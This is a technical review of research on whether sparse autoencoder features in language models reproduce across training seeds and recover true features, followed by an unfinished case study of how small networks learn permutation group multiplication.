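Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 to estimate how often each latent reappears. For each latent in one reference SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The average latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of runs, but about half the latents reappeared in at least 95 per cent of runs and a tenth in at most 5 per cent.

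Gerasimov and colleagues call the first group stable and the second unstable. To compare their importance, they deleted latents from the SAE's approximation, then substituted it for the original activations in GPT-2. Because stable latents are active more than twice as often, they compared deleting stable latents with deleting four times as many unstable ones. Deleting stable latents still did much more damage, both to the approximation and to GPT-2's prediction of the next word. The labels of unstable latents mentioned substrings 39 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for stable latents, whose labels more often described phrases and grammatical roles.

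This is good evidence that recurring latents capture something important in the activations, but weaker evidence that each one is a unit of the model's computation. Training strongly favors representing directions that account for much of the variation, whatever the seed, so accounting for much of the variation can make a latent recur and also make its removal harmful. Removing a direction also destroys whatever information lies along it, even if the model divides that information up differently.

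The stability scores depend on the model. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply.

### Different latents for the same plane

The share of unstable latents fell at first with more training, then levelled off. It was still about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens. Gerasimov and colleagues think many of these latents are different descriptions of the same structure.

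Suppose a model represents the time of day as a point on a circle in some plane of its activation space. One SAE might cover the plane with three latents pointing at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can rebuild any point in the plane with at most two active latents. But each latent is 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart, a cosine of 0.5, so by the usual rule none of these latents match. Both SAEs are right about the plane, but there is no particular reason to treat either set of three directions as the model's own.

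Gerasimov and colleagues tested this mechanism on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of them confined to a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. Latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the planes themselves were similar across runs.

The evidence in GPT-2 is less clear. Unstable latents from one run occupied much the same region of activation space as those from another, and this region was smaller than the one stable latents occupied. But its effective dimension was around 60 per cent of that of the whole space, so finding the same region again is a much weaker result than finding the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that some unstable latents may have other causes.

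Researchers can address this by interpreting the plane rather than individual latents. A claim that the model stores the time of day in this plane could still hold after retraining, but a claim about the latent at 120 degrees would not.

### Dictionary size and type

Agreement also depends heavily on how many latents the SAE has. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues trained an SAE with only 15 latents to sort a reasoning model's sentences by type of reasoning step (*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, 2026). They retrained it with five seeds and, in an average comparison, matched 14 of the 15 latents (93.3 per cent).

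| Study | Model | Latents | Result across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venhoff and colleagues | ORZ-7B | 15 | 93.3% matched |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 16,384 | Average cosine 0.82 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | About 75% average chance of reappearing |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% shared |
| Song and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | 65,536 | Average cosine 0.79 |
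| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | 30% shared |

The measures differ, so the table doesn't show a single trend. An average cosine of 0.8, for instance, does not mean that 80 per cent of latents match.

Venhoff and colleagues reasonably take their result as evidence that the categories do not depend on the seed, but they do not assume that the model uses the 15 directions. They think the directions SAEs find explain variation but may not cause behaviour, so they trained a separate set of vectors to produce each type of reasoning.

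Principal component analysis (PCA), an older method, shows that perfect agreement across seeds can mean little. It finds the directions along which data vary most and needs no random starting point, so repeating it on the same data always gives the same directions. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) changed the data instead, applying PCA and SAEs to two models that turn texts into vectors, using five collections of text. Between collections, typically 1 per cent of the PCA directions matched, and never more than 15 per cent, compared with 26 to 59 per cent for SAEs with 16,384 latents.

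Peng and colleagues see this as support for a theory that the vectors are sums of a fixed set of "atomic" features. They prove that, under certain conditions, a small SAE will find the most common atoms, and larger SAEs will keep them and add rarer ones. As predicted, about 70 per cent of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents also appeared in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. The theory would explain why rare latents are the least reproducible.

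Agreement across datasets and dictionary sizes is harder to achieve than agreement across seeds, and it makes a feature less likely to be an artifact of one dataset. But the vectors in this study are the models' final output, so the result is about how the models arrange information, not how later layers use it. Small SAEs can also merge separate features. One latent in a 4,096-latent SAE responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers franchise. A larger SAE had separate latents for the three.

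Researchers disagree about which type of SAE is most stable. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with an L1 penalty than with TopK, while Song and colleagues found the reverse, with scores of 0.47 for standard SAEs and 0.82 for TopK on Pythia-160M. Gerasimov and colleagues, like Paulo and Belrose, found standard SAEs more stable. In Gerasimov's tests, 81 per cent of latents were stable in a standard SAE and 52 per cent in a TopK SAE with about the same number of active latents, but the standard SAE explained less of the variation in the activations (83 against 89 per cent).

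The conflict may come from how studies treat latents that almost never activate. Song and colleagues found many such latents in their standard SAEs, and these lowered the average. A ranking of SAE types may therefore depend on which latents the researcher counts.

### The same direction with a different effect

Two latents can point the same way but respond to different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether matched latents have the same effect on a model. He used DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that turn images into vectors, and trained five SAEs in each of three settings. For each pair of matched latents, he removed one latent's contribution from the network, recorded how the output changed, and then did the same with its partner. If the changes are δ and δ′, the error is

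$$
\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2}
$$

where the sums run over the test images. A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25, which means that the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

Of the matched pairs, 12 per cent passed at layer 6 of DINOv2, 41 per cent at layer 11 of SigLIP, and 70 per cent at layer 11 of DINOv2 with half as many latents. No pair passed when Li shuffled the partners, so matching by direction does find latents with related effects. But it also pairs many latents that behave differently. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs with encoder and decoder cosines both above 0.7 failed.

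A formula for the error at the layer where the researcher removes the latent helps to explain this:

$$
1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho
$$

Here *c* is the cosine between the decoder directions, ρ measures how closely the latents' activations follow each other across images, and *r* is the ratio of their overall strengths. If two latents have identical directions and strengths (*c* = *r* = 1) but their activations match only moderately (ρ = 0.8), the error is 0.4 and the pair fails. The formula also shows that the usual threshold is lenient, because the error at this layer cannot fall to 0.25 unless the cosine between the directions is at least 0.87, however well the activations match.

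Li found that this error predicted the result at the output better than the cosines did. Among 2,560 pairs in each setting, predictions based on the error were wrong for 23 to 34 pairs, compared with 57 to 86 for the cosines. One pair had an error of only 0.18 at the layer but 0.45 at the output, and the discrepancy persisted on new images.

Matching latents by their effect is a stricter test of whether two SAEs found the same thing, but it does not show that the thing is a unit of the model. Two latents that subtract the same vector from the same parts of every image will have the same effect either way.

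### Training SAEs to agree

Several methods make SAEs agree more, for different reasons. Archetypal SAEs, introduced in 2025, build each latent's direction from a fixed set of reference points in the data, and their developers reported more stable latents. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, found that the runs being compared had started with identical decoder directions, so the SAEs agreed perfectly before training.

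Disagreement here is the average cosine distance between matched latents, where 0 means identical directions. On activations from DINOv2, ordinary SAEs with random starts scored 0.433 and archetypal SAEs scored 0.243. Ordinary SAEs given the same fixed start scored 0.068, lower than both. When both kinds started at random in a test on Pythia-160M, the ordinary SAEs converged faster and reached a final distance of about 0.17, compared with 0.35 for the archetypal SAEs. The experiments covered only one layer of each model and few settings, but they show that the fixed start alone could produce the reported agreement.

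Brzozowski and Chung therefore distinguish stability, where runs agree at the end of training, from stabilization, where runs start apart and become more alike. Only stabilization shows that the data led the runs to the same answer. A shared starting point can also affect comparisons between layers. One study matched latents across neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 using a public collection of SAEs. Paulo and Belrose later learned from the developers that every SAE in the collection had started from the same seed, and they suspect that the matches depended on this shared seed.

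Brzozowski and Chung also point out that cosines can mislead if researchers don't first subtract the average activation. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. After subtracting their average, (10, 0), they point in opposite directions.

Another method, Mutual Feature Regularization, trains several SAEs together and rewards them for learning similar features. This may be a good way to find features that suit all the runs, but their agreement is no longer independent evidence because they were trained to agree. Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled latents from separately trained SAEs and used the most reproducible ones to start a new SAE. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activations nearly as well as an ordinary SAE. Some of its latents became less reproducible during this training, which suggests that low-stability directions can still be useful.

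In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) checked whether more agreement between seeds came with better control of the model. They added a small penalty on large weights to TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. Among latents that remained in use, the share found in all three seeds rose from under 2 per cent to about 35 per cent. But about 90 per cent of the latents dropped out of use, and Jedryszek and Crook suspect much of the benefit came from the smaller dictionary. They did not train an ordinary SAE of that size for comparison.

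They then used individual latents' directions as steering vectors and asked a language model whether the text had moved towards the concept in the latent's label. The success rate was 6.3 per cent for the ordinary SAE and 13.0 per cent for the penalised one. However, the test left out latents without a valid label, which excluded none of the 300 sampled from the ordinary SAE but 115 of the 300 sampled from the penalised one. Counting those 115 as failures would reduce the penalised SAE's rate to 8.0 per cent (72 successes in 900 attempts).

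## Why every seed can settle on the same wrong features

If the training loss is lower for the wrong features than for the true ones, retraining with a new seed does not help, because every run moves towards the same wrong features. This can happen with only two features and a single latent. Researchers have also produced it in larger artificial datasets, where they know the true features, and have found signs of it in language models.

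### One latent and two features

Suppose a layer represents two features, "animal" and "dog", as the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Every input is about an animal and half are about dogs, so half of the activations are (1, 1) and the rest are (1, 0). We train an SAE with one latent and without the bias, the constant vector that SAEs usually add to every approximation.

Let θ be the angle between the latent's direction and "animal". The best the SAE can do for each input is to choose the nearest point along that direction. The squared error is then sin²θ for (1, 0) and 1 − sin 2θ for (1, 1), so the expected squared error is

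$$
E(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sin^2\theta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)
$$

| Angle from "animal" | Error for other animals | Error for dogs | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (the true feature) | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 20° | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 31.7° | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| 45° | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 90° | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The average error is lowest at about 32 degrees, where tan 2θ = 2. The true "animal" direction is perfect for half the inputs but misses "dog" completely in the other half. Tilting it towards "dog" replaces one large error with two small ones, which lowers the average from 0.50 to about 0.19.

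The error has no other minimum, so every run in which the latent activates at all ends at the same direction, whatever the seed. More data would not change the result. The latent's cosine similarity with "animal" is 0.85, above the usual threshold of 0.7, so it would count as a match even though it activates about 1.6 times as strongly for dogs as for other animals.

The amount of mixing depends on how often the features occur together. If a share *p* of the inputs contain "animal" alone and a share *q* contain both "animal" and "dog", the best angle satisfies tan 2θ = 2*q*/*p*. The angle is about 6 degrees when dogs occur in a tenth of the inputs, and it reaches zero only if they never occur.

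A bias would solve this example, because it could represent "animal", which is always present, and leave the latent free to represent "dog". It does not solve the problem in general.

### Hedging

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained SAEs, each with a single latent and a bias, on two perpendicular features. The general feature was present in a quarter of the inputs, and the specific one in a fifth of those. The latent still mixed the two features, and its cosine with the specific one was about a quarter of its cosine with the general one. An SAE with too few latents blends correlated features into the latents it has, which they call feature hedging.

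When the two features were negatively correlated, the latent took on a negative amount of the feature it was not tracking. When they were independent, the latent was correct, but the bias absorbed part of the other feature. A stronger sparsity penalty removed the mixing for some positively correlated features, but not for negatively correlated ones or for a specific feature that never occurs without the general one. In those two cases, mixing does not make the latent activate more often, so the penalty does not discourage it.

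One test for hedging in Gemma-2-2B added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it alongside a copy without the additions. If the old latents had contained components of missing features, they should lose those components once the new latents represent the features. The old latents did move more along the new latents' directions than along random ones. The effect was strongest in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer but was still present with 65,536. Hedging predicts this change, but the test cannot measure how far the old latents were from the true features.

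### Too few active latents

An SAE with enough latents can still mix features if too few are allowed to be active at once. Researchers usually treat the average number of active latents, called L0, as a free choice between a simpler description and a more accurate one. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue that L0 has a correct value, the average number of true features in an input.

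Their smallest test used five perpendicular features, with two present on average. One of the five tended to occur with each of the others. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They then initialized another SAE with the correct features but set its L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away from them. The latents for the other four features each gained a component of the one they tended to occur with. When that feature instead tended not to occur with the others, the component was negative. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might similarly gain a meaningless negative component of a Harry Potter feature, because the two rarely occur together.

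A larger test had 50 features, with 11 present on average. An SAE with an L0 of 5 mixed features in every latent and had a mean squared error of 2.73. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also built an SAE by hand from the true features, with the same limit of five active latents. Its error was 4.88, so choosing the SAE with the lower error would mean discarding the correct one. An SAE with an L0 of 18 also mixed features, but many of its latents remained correct.

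They prove that when L0 is too low, the true dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error. The proof covers a simplified TopK SAE without biases, and requires that some inputs contain more features than the number of latents that may be active. Suppose features *i* and *j* are both present, but only the latent for *i* is active. If we tilt this latent towards *j* by a small amount ε, the error on such inputs falls in proportion to ε. On all other inputs it rises only in proportion to ε², so a small enough tilt always helps. The slope of the expected error at the true dictionary is

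$$
-2\,P(A)\;\mathbb{E}\left[m_i m_j \mid A\right]
$$

where *A* is the event that *j* is present without its latent while latent *i* is active, and *m*ᵢ and *m*ⱼ are the strengths of the two features. In the animal example, *A* has probability one half and both strengths are 1, so the slope is −1.

The theorem does not explain the negative components. Feature strengths are positive, so under its assumptions the slope always favours a positive mixture. The SAEs in the experiments had biases, which may account for the difference. But in both the theorem and the experiments, the mixing comes from which features occur together in the data, and this is the same for every seed.

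Correcting an SAE's L0 late in training may not fix its wrong features. In the larger test, an SAE whose L0 rose gradually from 2 to 11 still had many wrong latents at the end, while one whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 learned the correct features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso average the absolute cosine over all pairs of latents to detect a wrong L0 without knowing the true features. Latents that share an unwanted component point in more similar directions. For example, if two otherwise perpendicular latents each have a cosine of 0.3 with a third feature, their cosine with each other is 0.09. In the artificial data, the average was lowest at the true L0 across five seeds.

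In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the average rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 near 200 also did best on a separate test, in which a classifier recognises properties of a text from a few latents. Most of the public SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso surveyed had an L0 below 100, which suggests that many SAEs in use mix features. But the evidence is less clear than in the artificial data. In one Gemma layer the average was nearly flat over a wide range of L0, and the detector assumes that true features are close to perpendicular. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the detector mainly for ruling out values of L0 that are too low.

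### Absorption

Adding latents reduces hedging but allows a different error. Suppose the SAE in the animal example has two latents, and only one may be active at a time. It can then reconstruct every input perfectly with latents pointing along (1, 0) and (1, 1). The first is active for cats and horses but not for dogs. The second is active for dogs and represents "animal" and "dog" together. The true features, (1, 0) and (0, 1), would need two active latents for every dog. An L1 penalty favours the same wrong latents, because the activations for a dog add up to 2 with the true features and only 1.41 with the wrong ones.

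In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this "feature absorption". They first showed it with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with another, more general one, the latent for the general feature stopped activating wherever the latent for the specific feature was active.

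They then found a similar case in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. One latent is active for most words that start with S, but for "short" a latent specific to that word is active instead. The "short" latent points only slightly along the direction that a probe finds for "starts with S", about a fifth as much as the general latent does, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Deleting the "short" latent greatly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter of "short". When they first removed the latent's "starts with S" component, deleting the rest had no significant effect.

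This gap would not show up in the general latent's top examples. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. They warn that it makes latents unreliable for detecting behavior such as deception, where missing a case could be serious.

| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| What the features must be like | Correlated | One occurs only with the other |
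| Which part of the training causes it | The reconstruction error | The pressure to use few latents |
| What goes wrong | The latent's direction mixes features | The general latent is silent where the specific one is active |
| Effect of adding latents | Less hedging | More absorption |

This makes it hard to choose an SAE size that avoids both absorption and hedging. Matryoshka SAEs, which train the first few latents to reconstruct the activations on their own, reduce absorption. But *Feature Hedging* reports that they hedge more, because those first latents behave like a very small SAE.

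Absorption affects both a latent's direction and when it is active, so agreement between directions does not show that latents are active on the right inputs. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that even with a fixed list of directions, there is always a second set of latent activations that reconstructs the data equally accurately but differs on some inputs. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) shows that SAEs and related methods can reach zero reconstruction error without recovering interpretable features.

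### Thousands of known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether researchers could avoid hedging and low L0 if they knew the right settings. They used 3,200 artificial features in 100 dimensions and, as in real data, made a few features common and most rare. They gave each SAE as many latents as there were features and set its L0 to the true value of 20. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

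All four SAE designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance in the activations, but an ordinary TopK SAE recovered 43 per cent of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent. BatchTopK limits the number of active latents across a batch of inputs instead of for each input, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each latent.

Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. Song and colleagues had found on a real model that common latents also agree best across seeds. Runs could therefore agree on a small set of correct latents while all missing the same rare features, and it would then be a mistake to treat that set as complete.

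When all 3,200 features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent of them, while BatchTopK recovered 3. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a strict limit on the number of active features for each input allows fewer alternative solutions. The three less successful designs still explained about two thirds of the variance, so the problem was hard to detect from reconstruction alone.

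Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, found an even larger gap between consistency and correctness. The study trained SAEs from 20 seeds in each of ten settings, on data with 256 features in 64 dimensions. All 200 SAEs reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, and the final losses within each setting agreed to three decimal places, but none of the SAEs recovered the full set of features. In the best setting, an average of 3.6 per cent of the features had a latent of their own with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. The share of latents active on each input was at least ten times the share of true features present.

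The seeds agreed in their losses, which shows that training reliably reached the same level of performance, but different seeds could reach it with different directions. Longer training did not help in the setting where Plascencia tried it, and 3,300 further runs with a more common training procedure also failed to recover the features. The percentage of features recovered does depend on the cosine threshold, however. In the best setting, about 13 per cent of the features had a latent with a cosine of at least 0.90.

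Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a more realistic test, *SynthSAEBench*, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Most of the features belong to hierarchies, such as animal, dog and golden retriever, and an average of 34 are present at once. The SAEs had only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than there are features. They trained five SAEs with different seeds for each setting, and for most designs the scores varied so little between seeds that the spread was invisible on their graphs.

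The F1 score measured how well each latent detected its closest feature, with 1 meaning that the latent was active exactly when the feature was present. The best design, Matryoshka, averaged about 0.88. Simple probes trained with the correct answers averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the information needed to detect those features was in the activations.

Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed the data better than the other designs but were among the worst at finding the features. They choose their active latents one at a time, each to fit whatever the previous ones left over. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, these SAEs reconstructed the activations better but recovered the features less well, because they were using accidental overlaps between features to reduce the error.

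### Scores that repeat but do not track the truth

Researchers cannot calculate recovery for a real language model, so they use indirect scores to compare SAEs. Many of these scores are collected in the SAEBench suite. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested whether the scores repeat by running each benchmark five times on one public SAE for Gemma-2-2B. To test whether the scores measure quality, he trained 35 SAEs on the SynthSAEBench data and compared their scores on artificial versions of the benchmarks with how well they had recovered the known features.

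Three of the benchmarks work as follows:

- Sparse probing trains a classifier to recognise a property from a few latents.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier, for example one trained on data in which all doctors are men. It switches off the latents most associated with the unwanted property and measures how much of the bias disappears.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) switches off the latents most important for recognising one class, such as one profession, and checks whether this harms the recognition of that class more than of others.

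| Benchmark | Spread over five runs, relative to the average | Correlation with correct directions | Correlation with correct activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 1.2% | +0.70 | +0.31 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 4.4% | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 2.8% | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 6.2% | −0.64 | −0.42 |

With 500 latents, SCR scores varied by only about 6 per cent between runs, but better SAEs tended to score lower. With 10 latents, SCR did better on average but still ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. On Gemma-2-2B, the 500-latent SCR and TPP scores also fell during training, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse.

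A score can also be repeatable because it hardly varies between SAEs. When the classifier in the artificial sparse probing test could use 16 latents, almost every SAE scored above 0.99, although their average cosine similarity with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin rates a newer version of sparse probing, with 113 datasets instead of 5, as the most reliable benchmark he tested. He could not use known features to check automated scoring of labels, because artificial features have no meaning that words can describe.

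### From artificial data to language models

In all these tests, activations are sums of fixed directions, one for each feature. Language models may not always work this way. For features that lie on a circle, like the time of day in the earlier example, the percentage of true features recovered has no clear meaning. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they are correlated, and that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to include in such tests.

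SynthSAEBench nevertheless argues that artificial data provide a minimum standard. SAEs assume that features are directions, so a design that fails on data built that way is unlikely to work in a real model. The benchmark also reproduces several patterns known from language models, such as probes outperforming SAEs and Matryoshka SAEs performing well despite poor reconstruction.

Failure on artificial data is a good reason to distrust a design, but the argument depends on the artificial data being easier than real activations in every way that matters. Researchers cannot check whether they are, and small changes to the data can have large effects on the results. In the experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, making the features equally common raised TopK's recovery from 43 to 99.9 per cent. In Chanin's audit, the correlation between SCR and the recovery of the true directions ranged from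 +0.90 to −0.10 across reasonable variants of the artificial data.

Mathematical results about the lowest possible loss need similar caution. A proof for two features predicts that an SAE will merge a specific feature with the general one it depends on. Plascencia found no latent that met a strict definition of such a merger in any of the 3,500 runs. The proof assumes that the SAE finds the best latent activations for every input, but a real SAE estimates them with a simple encoder. The animal example is safer in this respect because its error has only one minimum, but a real SAE has thousands of latents that interact.

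Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, show how a prediction can need revision on the way to a real model. They calculated when it is cheaper to represent a family of concepts, such as apple, banana and pear, with one latent for "fruit" than with a latent for each. If *k* members are present, each differs from the shared direction by an amount α, and each active latent costs λ, the single latent is cheaper when

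$$
\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}
$$

For three members with α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.375. Comparing losses on artificial data gave results that agreed with the formula in all 30 settings, which mainly confirms the algebra. SAEs trained on such data switched roughly where the formula predicted in 12 of 16 settings. On Pythia-160M, the result of Zhang and colleagues' preregistered test depended largely on family size, so they developed another measure for whole families instead of single latents. This measure showed the predicted pattern in families they had not used to develop it, which supports a looser version of the theory but not the exact threshold.

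The artificial experiments show that SAEs can have low reconstruction error and agree completely across seeds but still learn wrong features, even when the assumptions behind SAEs hold. They do not measure what share of the latents in a language-model SAE are wrong. The evidence that these errors occur in real models comes from tests on those models, such as deleting the "short" latent or adding new latents to a trained SAE. Retraining with another seed and the same settings would probably repeat the error. To check a particular latent, researchers can instead look for inputs that fit its label but do not activate it, and test whether its direction changes when the SAE has more latents or a higher L0.

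## One explanation for every trained network: the case of group multiplication

Small networks can learn to combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging objects. In 2023, three researchers analysed dozens of such networks and concluded that all of the networks use the same algorithm, which multiplies matrices. A year later, a second group repeated the experiment and found almost no sign of matrix multiplication, and a third group then showed that both earlier groups had missed part of the mechanism. The 2023 agreement was stronger than agreement between SAEs because the researchers had retrained the model itself and changed its task and architecture.

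### Permutations, subgroups and matrices

Three cards, A, B and C, can lie in six orders. A permutation is a rule for moving cards between positions, such as "swap the first two". To multiply two permutations, we do one and then the other. Swapping the first two cards and then the last two turns ABC into BAC and then BCA. Doing the same swaps in the opposite order gives CAB. Five cards have 120 permutations, which together form the group S₅. There are 14,400 ordered pairs of these permutations to multiply.

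A subgroup is a smaller collection of permutations in which combining or undoing members always gives another member. With three cards, "do nothing" and "swap the last two" form a subgroup, because both leave the first card in place. A subgroup and its shifted copies, called cosets, divide the whole group into equal parts. Here each of the three cosets contains the two permutations that send the first card to a particular place. The even permutations, which take an even number of swaps, also form a subgroup. Its two cosets are the even and the odd permutations.

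A representation assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying two permutations' matrices gives the matrix for the combined permutation. The simplest one puts a 1 in row *i*, column *j* if the permutation moves the card in position *i* to position *j*. The table gives the matrices for the two swaps above and their product, row by row.

| Matrix | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
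| Swap the first two | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Swap the last two | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Product | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |

Row 1 of the product has its 1 in third place, so the first card ends up third, as in BCA.

These matrices never change a list of equal numbers. Setting that direction aside leaves smaller matrices, called the standard representation, with one dimension fewer than the number of cards. With three cards, these are the rotations and reflections of a triangle whose corners stand for the positions. With four, they are the rotations and reflections of a tetrahedron. The standard representation is irreducible, meaning it does not split into smaller representations. S₅ has seven irreducible representations, including the sign representation, which is 1 for even permutations and −1 for odd ones.

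A matrix's trace is the sum of its diagonal entries, also called the character of the permutation. For the simple matrices above, the trace equals the number of cards that stay in place, and for the standard representation it is one less. In both cases it is largest for "do nothing".

### The matrix account

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks with one layer of neurons to multiply two permutations, *a* and *b*. The network gives every candidate answer *c* a score, or logit, and chooses the highest:

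$$
\text{score}(c) = \text{bias}(c) + \sum_i u_i(c)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(L_i(a) + R_i(b)\big)
$$

Neuron *i* receives one number from each permutation, *L*ᵢ(*a*) and *R*ᵢ(*b*), and *u*ᵢ(*c*) is its weight on answer *c*. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the networks use this formula to carry out three steps:

1. Turn *a* and *b* into matrices ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*).
2. Multiply the matrices to get ρ(*ab*).
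3. Score each candidate *c* by the trace of ρ(*ab*)ρ(*c*⁻¹), where *c*⁻¹ undoes *c*. If *c* is the right answer, undoing it returns every card to its place, and the trace is as large as possible.

They had four lines of evidence from a network trained on S₅:

- **Scores.** The scores had a correlation of 0.77 with the character of the standard representation and 0.51 with that of the sign representation. Together the two explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the scores.
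- **Weights.** The same two representations accounted for essentially all of the weights from the inputs and 94 per cent of those to the outputs.
- **Neurons.** Of 128 neurons, 119 used only the standard representation, 7 used only the sign representation and 2 were always off. From the neurons' activity, the researchers could extract the matrices ρ(*ab*) almost perfectly.
- **Deletions.** Removing the standard ρ(*ab*) from the neurons' activity raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Removing everything except what the algorithm needs did no harm.

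In the standard neurons, ρ(*ab*) accounted for only 11 per cent of the variance, compared with almost 40 per cent each for ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*). The figure for ρ(*ab*) fitted the explanation less well than the other results did.

Chughtai and colleagues then applied the analysis to seven groups, including addition on a clock with 113 hours and the symmetries of polygons. They used two architectures and four seeds for each. In every setting, a few representations explained at least 93 per cent of the weights on average, but which representations these were varied between networks. Over 50 seeds on S₅, the sign and standard representations were the most common, and the six-dimensional one never appeared. The researchers concluded that all the networks ran the same algorithm with different representations.

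### The coset account

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the setup with 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆. When they plotted the values that a neuron received from all the permutations, they saw only a few distinct numbers, and these matched the cosets of a subgroup. S₅ has 156 subgroups, so they could test every one of them on every neuron with the measure

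$$
C_H(f) = \frac{\sum_{\text{cosets of } H} \mathrm{Var}(f \text{ within the coset})}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}
$$

The score is zero if the neuron's input *f* is constant within each coset of the subgroup *H*. One neuron's score fell from 2.96 to less than 0.00001 over 30,000 training steps. In the trained networks, more than 99 per cent of neurons scored below 1 for some subgroup, and most of those scored below a millionth. Deleting the remaining neurons did not change the accuracy of 126 of the 128 S₅ networks.

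The simplest neurons detect whether the product is even or odd. One such neuron receives +1 from an even *a* and −1 from an odd one, with the signs reversed for *b*.

| *a* | *b* | Product | Sum of inputs | Output | Output of a neuron with opposite signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | Even | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Even | Odd | Odd | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Odd | Even | Odd | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Odd | Odd | Even | 0 | 0 | 0 |

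The neuron alone misses one of the two ways to get an odd product, because the ReLU replaces −2 with zero. Together with its opposite, it detects both. Every network that Stander and colleagues trained had at least two sign neurons.

Most other neurons track more specific facts, such as whether the product sends the first card to fifth place. Suppose *a* moves the first card to position *p*, and *b* moves the card in position *q* to fifth place. The product sends the first card to fifth place exactly when *p* = *q*. In an example from Stander and colleagues, the neuron receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 from *a*, depending on *p*, and the negative of the same list from *b*, depending on *q*. The sums are:

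| | *q* = 1 | *q* = 2 | *q* = 3 | *q* = 4 | *q* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| *p* = 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| *p* = 3 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| *p* = 4 | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| *p* = 5 | −8 | −6 | −4 | −2 | 0 |

If the neuron is active, the first card cannot end up fifth, and the output weights lower the score of every permutation that would put it there. If the neuron is inactive, the sum may be zero or negative, so the network again needs a second neuron with opposite signs. There are 25 combinations of card and position, and ruling out every wrong position for each card leaves only the correct permutation.

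### Why the evidence fitted both accounts

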